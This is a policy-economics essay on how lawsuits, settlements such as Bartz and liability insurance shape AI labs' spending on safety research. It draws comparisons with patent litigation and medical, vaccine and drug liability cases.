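Publishers also complain about what models write, and this may have some accidental benefit for safety. Engineers who build a filter to stop a chatbot reciting song lyrics might reuse part of it to block dangerous instructions. This would improve content filtering but would not help with the harder problem of keeping a capable system under human control.

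Even if labs were liable for the right kind of harm, they would spend too little on safety research. Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability* that safety discoveries are a public good, because other labs can use them without using them up and the lab that makes a discovery can rarely keep it secret. For example, if a $100 million research project would cut expected damages by $40 million at each of four labs, together they would save $160 million. But a lab that paid for the project alone would save only $40 million, so none of them would have a reason to do so. Weil would put liability at the centre of AI policy, but looks to prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy to fund this work.

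## Legal bills, insurance and the cash left for research

Copyright damages give a lab no reason to do alignment research, but the lab still has to pay them, and may take the money from research. Economists call this crowding out. Even liability for past conduct can cause it, because the lab has to pay whether or not any precaution could have reduced the debt. How much research a lab loses depends mainly on how much cash it has and how much of the bill an insurer pays.

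### How a claim reaches a budget

A lab pays its lawyers for years before any verdict. A hundred lawyers each billing 2,000 hours a year at $1,000 an hour would cost $200 million annually, which would ruin a small developer but is minor for Anthropic or OpenAI. Staff time may be harder to replace than money. Executives have to prepare testimony, and the engineers who built a model have to find documents and explain them. In an injury suit, those engineers are likely to include people who work on protecting users.

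US accounting rules require a company to record an expense for a lawsuit once a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Recording the expense lowers reported profit but uses no cash. If managers cannot estimate the loss, they may just describe the suit in the notes to the accounts. OpenAI's copyright suits may be at this stage. Managers can still hold back cash in response to a claim, so it may affect spending well before the company records an expense.

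Payment often comes even later. According to Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, Anthropic agreed to pay the *Bartz* settlement over two years: $300 million at preliminary approval, $300 million at final approval, and the rest in two instalments with interest. On that schedule, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion by the end of August 2026 and still owed $450 million. Its revenue and cash grew enormously in the meantime, so the delay made the debt much easier to pay.

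Arena and Julio (2023), in *Litigation Risk Management Through Corporate Payout Policy*, examined a broad sample of US corporate lawsuits and found that companies facing significant litigation risk paid lower dividends but bought back more of their own shares, so their total payouts did not fall. This gave the companies more flexibility, because a company can stop buying back shares more easily than it can cut a regular dividend.

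A lab that depends on investors' money has no dividend to cut when it faces a large legal bill. It may not be able to cut much computing either. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, require payment regardless of demand. The lab could still cut hiring, pay and any computing it has not yet committed to buy. Managers would probably protect work that brings in revenue soon and any safety work that a court is monitoring. Long-term safety research does not fall into either group, so it looks the most exposed to cuts. This prediction is based on managers' incentives, and no lab publishes accounts detailed enough to test it.

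### What an insurance premium does

Insurance turns a large loss that may never happen into a smaller cost that the company pays every year. Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, use a simple model to show when this is worthwhile. Without insurance or extra precautions, a company's expected value is

Π − pE[L] − pqC

Π is the company's profit if nothing goes wrong, p is the chance of an accident, and E[L] is the average loss if one happens. A severe loss can cause financial distress, which may force the company to abandon good investments or go bankrupt. The chance of distress after an accident is q, and the cost of that distress is C.

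Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that loses it $1 billion, and half of such losses would cause financial distress costing another $2 billion. Its expected annual loss is $10 million from accidents and $10 million from distress. Insurance that removes both is worth buying for $15 million a year, even though the insurer charges $5 million more than it expects to pay out. A richer company that could absorb the loss without distress has an expected annual loss of only $10 million, so the same policy is not worth buying.

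An insured company may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. If a $4 million safeguard would halve the chance of an accident but the premium stays at $15 million, the company saves nothing by buying the safeguard. An insurer that can check the safeguard might cut the premium to $7.5 million, and then the company would buy it. In the model, too, insurance and precaution are partial substitutes, so more of one reduces the benefit of the other.

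Trout lists other ways insurers can limit moral hazard. They can make customers pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, require particular precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse a claim after gross negligence. Some insurers have written private safety codes, paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The net effect depends on whether the insurer's supervision prevents more harm than the moral hazard causes.

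An insurer could, for example, require a lab to test a model's behaviour before each release, or to limit what the lab's AI agents can do without human approval. To set the premium properly, the insurer would need to know whether the tests work. It would need people as skilled as the lab's own safety researchers to judge this, and access to systems the lab would rather keep private.

### How little cover the labs have

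Insurers have much less money at stake in the labs' behaviour than the labs could lose. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Dey's Reuters summary of the article. One of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses.

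Even the higher figure is only a fifth of the *Bartz* settlement, or about two and a half days of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026. A single injury case could use up most of it. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

Insurers lack the data to price these risks and worry that losses could be extremely high. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* mentions their fear of "nuclear verdicts", which are unusually large jury awards. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that the industry broadly lacked enough capacity to cover model developers. Abrams points out that the policies protecting a company's directors and officers often exclude intellectual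 property disputes, the source of the largest claims so far.

In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic similarly warns that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits by investors, so the warning does not show what cover Anthropic tried to buy. But it matches what Aon said a year earlier, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent a shortage of insurance.

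The gap may narrow as insurers gather data. Cyber insurers also lacked historical data in the 2010s and suffered heavy losses before they raised premiums and narrowed their cover, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). As attacks became more common, insurers gathered data and learned which defences to recommend. They might learn about chatbot injuries in the same way, since there are already dozens of claims, but they cannot learn about catastrophes from repeated claims.

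OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The lab would fund the captive with investors' money, and the captive would pay claims. This could keep cash available for victims and spread the cost over several years. Because the lab would still bear the whole loss, a captive avoids the moral hazard of ordinary insurance. But because no outside insurer would have money at risk, it also lacks the main safety benefit of ordinary insurance, an independent inspector with a reason to be strict.

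An insurer with $300 million at stake also has little reason to be strict. If a new safeguard cut the chance of a total loss on that policy from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year, the insurer would save an average of $1.5 million a year. That might pay for a few experts, but not for a serious examination of every model a frontier lab releases.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout argues that governments should require the major labs to insure against catastrophes, where market forces do least to make them careful. His scheme would ban single-lab captives, which are insurers owned by the lab they cover, and encourage the labs to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers.

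Even a lab that couldn't afford to pay a large court judgment has to pay this year's insurance premium. An insurer shared by all the labs would also have no competitors, so it could refuse to cover a lab without losing it to a more lenient firm. It would also have a reason to fund safety research that helps every lab but that no single lab would pay for, because the insurer would pay less in damages across all of them.

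The nuclear industry is a partial precedent, which Trout examines alongside insurance for terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. US nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant, they must all pay into a shared fund. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A mutual insurer could give AI labs the same reason to watch one another.

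However, an insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit. Consider again a lab with $100 billion that could spend $2 billion to halve a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Suppose the law made it buy $50 billion of extra cover, far more than any reported policy. The safeguard would reduce expected damages by $250 million for the insurer and $500 million for the lab. Their combined saving of $750 million would not justify the $2 billion cost, even though the safeguard would reduce expected harm to the public by $5 billion.

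A law cannot create the missing insurance capacity either. A mutual insurer with four or five members could collect premiums for years and still go bankrupt after one disaster. The companies it was supposed to restrain would also own it, and they might agree on rules that suited them all. Trout's employer insures AI risks and might benefit from new demand, although it did not fund the research.

The scheme looks more promising as a way to pay for inspections than as a way to compensate victims. Trout's evidence that insurers can improve safety comes from other industries, and he accepts that they sometimes fail. The inspectors would still, like courts, have to know which precautions work.

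### Which companies gave up insurance in the 1980s

US manufacturers faced a shortage of product liability insurance in 1985 and 1986. Premiums rose to several times their previous level, while insurers offered lower limits and made customers bear more of each loss. In one survey of large companies, 48 per cent paid more than $500,000 for extra cover in 1986, compared with under 10 per cent in the preceding four years. Expected claims had risen, but not by enough to explain the whole increase in premiums, and insurers were also short of capital.

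Beatty and colleagues studied 115 companies that had insurance before the crisis, of which 55 kept it and 60 stopped buying it. They estimated how each company's finances in 1984 affected its chance of staying insured. Larger companies were more likely to stop, as the model predicts, because they could absorb a loss themselves. A one-standard-deviation increase in size lowered the chance of staying insured by 12 to 16 percentage points.

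In the main estimates, companies with no debt were 29 to 38 percentage points less likely to keep their insurance than companies with a little debt, though this result was weaker after accounting for managers' pay. Companies with a lot of debt were also likely to drop their insurance. A large claim was a greater threat to them, but their owners would lose less in a bankruptcy because lenders and claimants would bear much of the loss.

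Going without insurance didn't clearly make companies reckless. Over the next five years, the share prices of companies that stayed insured became much more volatile, while those of the uninsured companies changed less. Beatty and colleagues suggest that the uninsured companies had moved towards safer business. But companies chose whether to insure, so those that stopped may already have been making that move. The researchers also couldn't observe precautions directly, and a steadier share price is only loosely related to safer products.

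These manufacturers could buy insurance at a high price, but OpenAI apparently could not buy as much as it might need. Still, the 1980s findings suggest that even if insurers offered coverage, a lab might decline it if it were rich enough to pay its own claims, or so close to failure that claimants would bear most of the loss.

### Whether lawsuits take money from research

Companies without enough insurance often save for lawsuits. Arena and Julio (2015), in *The Effects of Securities Class Action Litigation on Corporate Liquidity*, found that companies more exposed to suits by investors held significantly more cash in anticipation. The exposure also affected their investment policy.

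South Korea offers a cleaner test because it introduced securities class actions in stages. Oliviero, Park and Zou (2024), in *Liquidity Effects of Litigation Risk*, found that companies significantly increased their cash holdings as the new law exposed them to suits. The increase was larger among companies that had trouble raising money and those without insurance for their directors and officers. Limited insurance and difficulty raising money may therefore reinforce each other.

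Almost none of the suits the labs have faced resemble investor suits over misleading financial statements. *Litigation Risk and Cash Holdings* (Malm and Kanuri, 2017) is more relevant because it also covers intellectual property, product liability and other suits. It found that companies facing each kind of suit held more cash. This is only a correlation, and plaintiffs may prefer to sue companies that have cash to pay them.

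Crane (2011) found the opposite response to litigation. Companies borrowed more and bought back shares, partly with their own cash, and did so more when they were closer to bankruptcy. That leaves less money for claimants to collect and less for research. A company's research budget may therefore suffer whether it saves for a lawsuit or moves money out of claimants' reach.

The best evidence that lawsuits reduce research comes from patents. Before 2006, a patent owner who proved infringement could almost automatically obtain an injunction, an order to stop using the technology. The threat was powerful because an injunction over a small infringement could shut down a whole product. To avoid one, Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry, paid a patent owner more than $610 million, over half its own revenue from the previous year. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the US Supreme Court ended automatic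 injunctions, which made patent suits less dangerous for defendants.

*Roadblock to Innovation* (Mezzanotti, 2017) compared nearly 20,000 companies before and after the ruling. Patent suits were more common in some technologies than in others, so the ruling helped some companies more. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to litigation, a company's patent applications rose 3 per cent more. In a smaller sample of listed companies, research and development spending relative to assets rose 8 per cent more. The paper's 2021 version reaches the same general conclusion.

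Mezzanotti found two reasons for this. Companies that had trouble raising money increased their research most, which suggests that legal costs had left them less money for it. Companies also moved into technologies where lawsuits were common, so the risk of being sued had been making some research less profitable. Even a company with plenty of cash would respond to that risk.

These patent cases resemble the copyright suits against labs because in both, the boundaries of someone's rights are unclear and a court could restrict a valuable product. Napster, a music-sharing service, had to close in 2001 because it could not comply with an order to block infringing songs. The *Bartz* settlement, by contrast, required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but left Claude, its AI model, on the market.

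If copyright owners could credibly threaten to shut down a model, the patent evidence suggests that labs would do less capability work, because they would expect to earn less from it. Alignment research doesn't depend on owning a particular set of books, so the threat wouldn't make it less worthwhile in the same way, and would reduce it mainly if the lab ran short of cash. A large copyright threat could therefore reduce capability work at a rich lab with little effect on its safety work.

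Lawsuits can also make managers cautious without costing the company much. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the managers on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made these suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) compared listed US companies before and after these laws, using 57,310 annual observations from 1976 to 2006.

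Companies spent more on research and obtained more patents in fields that were new to them when they had less reason to fear shareholder suits. The effect was stronger in industries with volatile share prices, where suits are more common. Lin and colleagues think managers had been avoiding research that might fail, because a failure can lower the share price and lead to a suit. The published version of *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), which also uses a matched sample of companies, supports the main result.

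Another study of the same laws, *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Corporate Cash Policy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), reports that companies held less cash and invested more after derivative suits became harder to bring. The extra investment came mainly from companies that had good growth opportunities or trouble raising money. Most AI developers have good growth opportunities, and small ones may also have trouble raising money.

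None of the main claims against the labs is a derivative suit, but Anthropic's stock-market listing makes one more likely. The company is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware has not adopted the stricter rule. A safety failure could prompt a derivative suit. After several Tesla cars caught fire in 2013 and Tesla's share price fell, a shareholder sued the company's managers.

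The threat of liability could either discourage or encourage safety work at a lab. Managers might avoid long-term alignment research that could produce nothing, just as they avoid other uncertain projects. But Delaware directors can be liable if they "utterly fail" to monitor risks central to the business, which gives them a reason to set up some oversight of dangerous models. The studies measure cash, patents and total research spending, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

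### What *Bartz* cost Anthropic relative to its means

The *Bartz* settlement would have been a serious expense for Anthropic when the company was smaller, but by late 2026 it could not have left the company short of money for research.

| Compared with | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised by mid-2025 | $17.2 billion | 8.7% |
| Money raised by October 2025 | $32 billion | 4.7% |
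| Cash in the October 2026 prospectus | $131 billion | 1.1% |
| That cash plus the November share sale | $212.3 billion | 0.7% |
| Commitments due within a year | $69.8 billion | 2.1% |
| All purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | 0.17% |

The October 2025 figure comes from Semafor. The first two rows compare the settlement with money raised, some of which Anthropic had already spent, so they understate the burden at the time. The later rows overstate the burden, because Anthropic had paid most of the settlement by October 2026 and the $450 million it still owed was about 0.3 per cent of its cash.

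The settlement looks larger when compared with Anthropic's cash flow, which Mowshowitz puts at $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The $1.5 billion was 38 per cent of that. A bill that size would have affected a company without savings, but Anthropic had raised enough from investors to pay it without cutting anything.

A rich lab that cuts safety research after a settlement like *Bartz* therefore can't convincingly blame a lack of cash, though it could still be under pressure to improve its reported results. If Anthropic had recorded the full $1.5 billion as an expense in the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss would have risen from $567 million to about $2.1 billion. Managers of a listed company might cut spending to reduce such a loss even with $131 billion available.

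A large lawsuit would bring a poorly funded developer closer to running out of money. Suppose it has $200 million and spends $150 million a year, enough to last 16 months. A lawsuit then forces it to set aside $50 million and spend $10 million a year on lawyers. Its money now lasts about 11 months. It has to cut its spending or raise more from investors, who know that some of their money may go to claimants.

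Closing a $15 million safety team would keep this company running for only about one more month. Computing is probably a larger expense, but managers may find it easier to dismiss a team that brings in no revenue than to break a computing contract. Evidence from patents and cash holdings suggests that lawsuits crowd out research most at companies like this. Insurance would help this company more than it would help Anthropic, but the premium would also have to come out of the $200 million.

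OpenAI is harder to classify because it has raised far more than a small developer but relies on investors to cover its losses. As long as they do, it can pay a settlement the size of the one in *Bartz* without cutting research. If they stopped, its computing commitments would threaten its research budget long before such a settlement did.

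## What lawsuits did to drug, vaccine and implant research

Medical companies have faced large injury lawsuits for decades, and researchers can trace their responses much better than those of AI labs. Patents and applications to sell new devices show what the companies were working on, and injury reports give some idea of whether their products became safer. This evidence comes from another industry, but medical injury suits are closer to the injury suits against OpenAI than patent or shareholder suits are.

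Companies report mixed effects from liability. In 1987, the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder interviewed 101 senior executives at the largest listed US companies. Over half the companies had added safety features because of liability, and about 20 per cent had decided not to introduce new products, according to Mark Geistfeld's research review on FindLaw. Few of these companies were medical, but *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993) reached a similar conclusion, based on interviews at three drug companies and a wider review of the evidence. It found that liability encouraged safer device designs but also led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally thought beneficial.

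### Research under moderate and very high liability

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why liability can push research either way. A product earns b before liability, and r is the chance that it injures someone. An injury costs the company H on average, including damages, lawyers and lost staff time, so the expected profit is b − rH. The company can pay x²/2 for a chance x of developing a new product. The most profitable choice is

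x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

Higher liability increases research on new products that are safer than the old ones, and reduces research on new products that are riskier.

The model assumes that the company keeps selling the old product if its research fails. If the company can stop selling it instead, the result changes when liability is very high. Suppose a device earns $50 million and has a 20 per cent chance of causing an injury claim. The company could work on a safer version that earns the same with a 10 per cent chance of a claim, or on a more ambitious device that earns $80 million with a 30 per cent chance. To have a chance x of success on either project, it must spend $50 million times x².

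| Cost of a claim | Old device | Chance of success it pays for: safer version | Chance of success it pays for: ambitious device |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | On sale | 0% | 30% |
| $100 million | On sale | 10% | 20% |
| $200 million | On sale | 20% | 10% |
| $250 million | Breaks even | 25% | 5% |
| $400 million | Withdrawn | 10% | 0% |
| $500 million | Withdrawn | 0% | 0% |

Up to $250 million, each increase in liability makes the safer version more attractive, because it saves the company more in claims. Above that, the company withdraws the old device, so there are no claims on it left to avoid. The safer version still carries some risk, and at $500 million it isn't worth developing either.

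The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found a pattern like this in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), using data on large US manufacturers in several industries from 1980 to 1984. They measured each company's exposure by its expected liability insurance costs relative to sales, and compared this with its research spending as a share of sales and its new product introductions.

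Research intensity rose with liability at low and moderate levels, and fell when liability was very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15 per cent. The effect came mainly from research on products rather than manufacturing processes. This fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid claims, since US courts were increasingly holding them liable for defective designs.

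The study compares companies, so it is weak evidence of causation. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that causality is hard to establish. He also reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and thinks this is because courts dislike unfamiliar risks. If so, some companies may have paid more for insurance because they did more research, which would produce the same correlation even if liability did not encourage research. The figures also don't show whether the new products were safer.

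A later study by Galasso and Luo avoids part of this problem by looking at changes in the law. From 1985 to 2005, several US states capped the damages that patients could receive from doctors for pain and suffering. *Punishing Robots* summarises the study's finding that a state's cap was associated with 15 per cent fewer medical device patents. The fall was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue, and there was no fall in the most valuable patents. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits apparently wanted fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes. Hospitals or schools that were liable for what an AI system told people might likewise demand safer systems from the labs.

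A frontier lab is hard to place on Viscusi and Moore's curve because the total cost of the closest match, the injury suits against OpenAI, is still unknown.

### Suppliers that stopped selling implant materials

The clearest case of liability suppressing medical research involved companies that did not make the faulty product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later, they found that the implants were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

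Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each jaw implant and earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant.

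DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of any permanent implant, including heart valves and pacemakers. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants were also frightening other suppliers, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning left the market in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Suppliers earned so little from implants that they lost almost nothing by leaving.

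Galasso and Luo examined 46,645 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, because patients or doctors might have lost interest in them, and compared other implants with devices that stay outside the body. Before 1990, patenting in the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, implant patenting fell 36 per cent relative to the other devices, and the gap grew as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, so the effect was not limited to early inventions.

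Other explanations fit less well. Foreign companies selling in the United States faced the same courts and customers but could buy materials abroad more easily, and their implant patenting fell less than that of US companies. The number of implant operations did not drop noticeably. DuPont's own research on the affected polymers did not fall, because the company had many other customers for those materials. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), also finds a large fall in implant patenting and no significant change in research on polymers.

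Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A supplier of raw materials or components is now exempt from liability if it takes no part in designing, testing or making the implant, and if the material is not defective. By 2016, suppliers had used the law in five cases and won them all. About four or five years after the law passed, implant patenting by US companies returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the law caused the recovery, since implant makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs. Patenting never rose above its old trend to make up for the lost years, so companies do not seem to have merely postponed the missing inventions.

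The loss of these devices cost an estimated $4.1 billion a year or more. This figure is rough and mostly leaves out the injuries the devices might have caused, so it cannot show that the public was worse off overall.

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where small companies build on general-purpose products from large suppliers. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* adds that these companies may be unable to pay for unexpected, uninsured harm. A frontier lab that sells access to its model is in DuPont's position. If a start-up's therapy chatbot harms someone and the start-up goes bankrupt, the claimant has a reason to sue the lab. The lab could make the model safer for distressed users, but it could also ban therapy companies from using it and lose little revenue.

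### Companies sued over their own devices

Lawsuits against medical device makers have had narrower effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced large groups of federal lawsuits over a particular type of device. While a company was being sued, its chance of applying to sell a new product of that type in a given year fell by about 40 per cent. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

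Companies returned to their earlier rate of introducing new products around the second year after a case ended. Competitors selling the same type of device cut back on new products about half as much as the company being sued. Neither group introduced fewer products in other categories, and the companies did not file fewer patents, so they apparently held back new products while continuing their research.

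One reason is that plaintiffs' lawyers may argue that a change to a device shows the old version was defective. States differ on whether they can use the change as evidence, but defence lawyers advise caution. This fits poorly with the standard model, in which liability makes companies fix problems sooner. A lab facing an injury suit might have the same worry about adding a safeguard, although it would also expect new claims if it left the problem in place.

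Some evidence suggests that the devices themselves became safer. Companies filed more safety-related patents during litigation, and the devices they introduced during and after it had fewer reported deaths and injuries. But no one had figures on how many patients used each device, so a less popular device could look safer than it was. Polinsky and Shavell (2009), however, argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that research has not found that liability significantly improves product safety, perhaps because companies already fear losing customers and have to satisfy regulators.

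*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* also found that companies have a reason not to disclose problems with their devices, because disclosure may lead to a lawsuit. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, and lawyers search them for cases. But from 1999 to 2019 it let makers of about 100 types of device file some reports in a database that it did not release. These hidden reports eventually numbered 5.8 million. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden reports did.

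### The whooping-cough vaccine

In the early 1980s, American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole pertussis bacteria and often caused fever, which sometimes led to seizures. Many parents believed that it also caused lasting brain damage, especially after a television documentary in 1982. The US health department's *Why is there a National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describes the belief that the vaccine caused neurological disorders as incorrect.

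Families sued anyway. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes an estimate by Alan Hinman, a federal immunisation official, that the 1984 suits claimed $1.3 billion. That was more than 20 times the vaccine's sales that year, which were less than $65 million at $2.80 a dose. Plaintiffs usually receive far less than they claim, but even a small fraction of that sum would have exceeded the profit on the vaccine.

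Manufacturers then had trouble buying insurance, and several stopped making the vaccine. By the end of 1985, only one company was making pertussis vaccine in the United States, according to NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025). The manufacturer Lederle charged $11.40 a dose in 1986. Higher prices led some doctors and clinics to buy less, and public health officials warned that the lawsuits threatened the development of new vaccines.

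In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a compensation programme that opened in 1988. People who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must apply to a federal court for compensation before they can sue the manufacturer, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court generally presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose funds the awards. Claimants can reject an award and sue the manufacturer, but the Act restricts what they can sue over, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Act bars claims of defective design.

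The scheme seems to have reduced prices and lawsuits. Lederle's president said the company had cut its price four times, to $5.41 a dose, because there were fewer federal suits and families could use the scheme, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Buyers also paid a tax of $4.56 a dose, so the total was $9.97, only about an eighth less than in 1986. Most of the extra cost had moved from the manufacturer's price into the tax, but the manufacturer could now predict that cost.

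The 1986 law's effect on supply was less complete. Economist Amy Finkelstein studied it together with two later policies that guaranteed more customers for vaccines, and found that companies began about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned. Because the later policies raised demand, legal protection cannot account for the whole increase. Even with legal protection in place, Wyeth stopped making its combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine around the start of 2001, and the United States ran short of several childhood vaccines over the next two years.

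A safer pertussis vaccine arrived after the law passed. It used purified parts of the bacteria and caused less fever and pain than the old vaccine, but its protection wears off sooner. The FDA licensed it for older children's booster doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996. Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, and the US government paid for some of the research, so it might have replaced the old vaccine even without the law.

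Every maker of a given vaccine pays the same tax, so a company that develops a safer version saves nothing directly, unlike the device maker in the example above. The scheme relies instead on the FDA and buyers to demand safety. A similar scheme for AI could compensate people quickly and keep developers in business, but unless the charge varied with risk, it would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on developers to make safer designs.

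### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and soon brought in about $2.5 billion a year. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, those taking Vioxx had 20 heart attacks and those taking an older painkiller, naproxen, had four. After seeing early results in March 2000, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that he thought they came from the way the drug worked. Merck publicly suggested instead that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The journal article on the trial left out three of the heart attacks, which Merck said had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis.

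Merck added information about heart risks to Vioxx's label in 2002 and kept selling the drug. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of use. Merck had good reason to expect lawsuits by then, but that had not been enough to make it stop sooner.

Merck decided to fight each claim in court instead of offering a general settlement. It lost the first trial in August 2005, when a Texas jury awarded $253 million to a widow. State limits on punitive damages cut the award to about $26 million, and an appeals court later threw out the verdict. Merck won most of the trials that followed. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, which came from about 47,000 groups of plaintiffs. Some analysts had expected it to owe $25 billion or more.

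Merck had spent over $1.2 billion on its defence by then, about a quarter of what it agreed to pay claimants. The spending was probably worthwhile for Merck, which supports Siliciano's concern that companies may get more from lawyers than from precautions. Merck also didn't need to take the money out of the company, as Purdue's owners did, or attempt a bankruptcy, as Johnson & Johnson did.

| Year | Merck's reported research spending |
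|---|---|
| 2004 | $4.0 billion |
| 2005 | $3.8 billion |
| 2006 | $4.8 billion |
| 2007 | $4.9 billion |

Merck's annual accounts show no lasting fall in research spending. Spending jumped in 2006, partly because it included about $0.8 billion for unfinished research acquired with other companies, but even without that it was slightly higher than in 2005. Merck was also cutting 7,000 jobs and about to lose the patent on its best-selling cholesterol drug, so the lawsuits were only one of the pressures on its budget. The settlement cost about as much as a year of research, but Merck had the money and needed new drugs to replace those losing patent protection. A rich AI lab would have similar reasons to protect its capability work. The accounts do not separate safety research from other research.

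### Paxil and the publication of trial results

In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over the antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but published only one. According to the complaint, the unpublished studies failed to show that Paxil worked for depression in this age group and suggested that it might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The FDA had not approved Paxil for children, but doctors could legally prescribe it to them.

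GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August. It paid $2.5 million, far less than the roughly $55 million it had earned from US prescriptions for young people in 2002. It also agreed to post online summaries of clinical trials for all its drugs, including trials with unfavourable results.

In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used the register to identify another possible danger. They combined 42 trials of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia, many of which they had found only there, and calculated that patients taking the drug had 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial found no such increase. The alarm may have been wrong, but outsiders could investigate the risk only because the company had published the data.

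Medical journals and Congress also pushed for more openness about trials. Leading journals announced in September 2004 that they would publish only trials that companies had registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required many trial results to be reported. The journals had been discussing the problem before the Paxil suit, so the suit was probably one cause among several. Companies were not always open, however. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to give the FDA some safety data on Avandia.

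Spitzer's suit differed from most injury claims in that the company had to change what it published, not only pay. The states now suing OpenAI also allege deception, so they could ask for a similar remedy, such as publishing safety test results. Ordinary damages might instead discourage disclosure, because each disclosure can help the next claimant.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company has to show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while AI labs can release most models without any regulator's approval. Polinsky and Shavell doubt the benefits of liability partly because regulation already does much to keep products safe. Liability might therefore improve safety more in AI, which is less regulated.

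Approval can also protect the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices became less common, and that the remaining lawsuits no longer reduced the number of new products. An AI lab has no equivalent approval to show a court, so it may face uncertainty for longer than a device maker.

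Medicine also has established ways to measure harm. Researchers can give one group Vioxx and another a placebo, then count the heart attacks. Few such trials exist for chatbots, and it is much harder to tell whether a conversation contributed to a suicide than whether a drug raises the rate of heart attacks across thousands of patients. Researchers also have no past cases from which to estimate the risk that a model might escape human control. Siliciano's doubts about whether managers know which precautions work therefore apply more strongly to AI labs than to drug companies.

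Device makers often delayed new products until a lawsuit ended. An AI lab that did this for seven years would have nothing competitive left to sell, so it is more likely to replace the model within months and defend the old one in court. The evidence in the case may then be about a system that nobody uses anymore.

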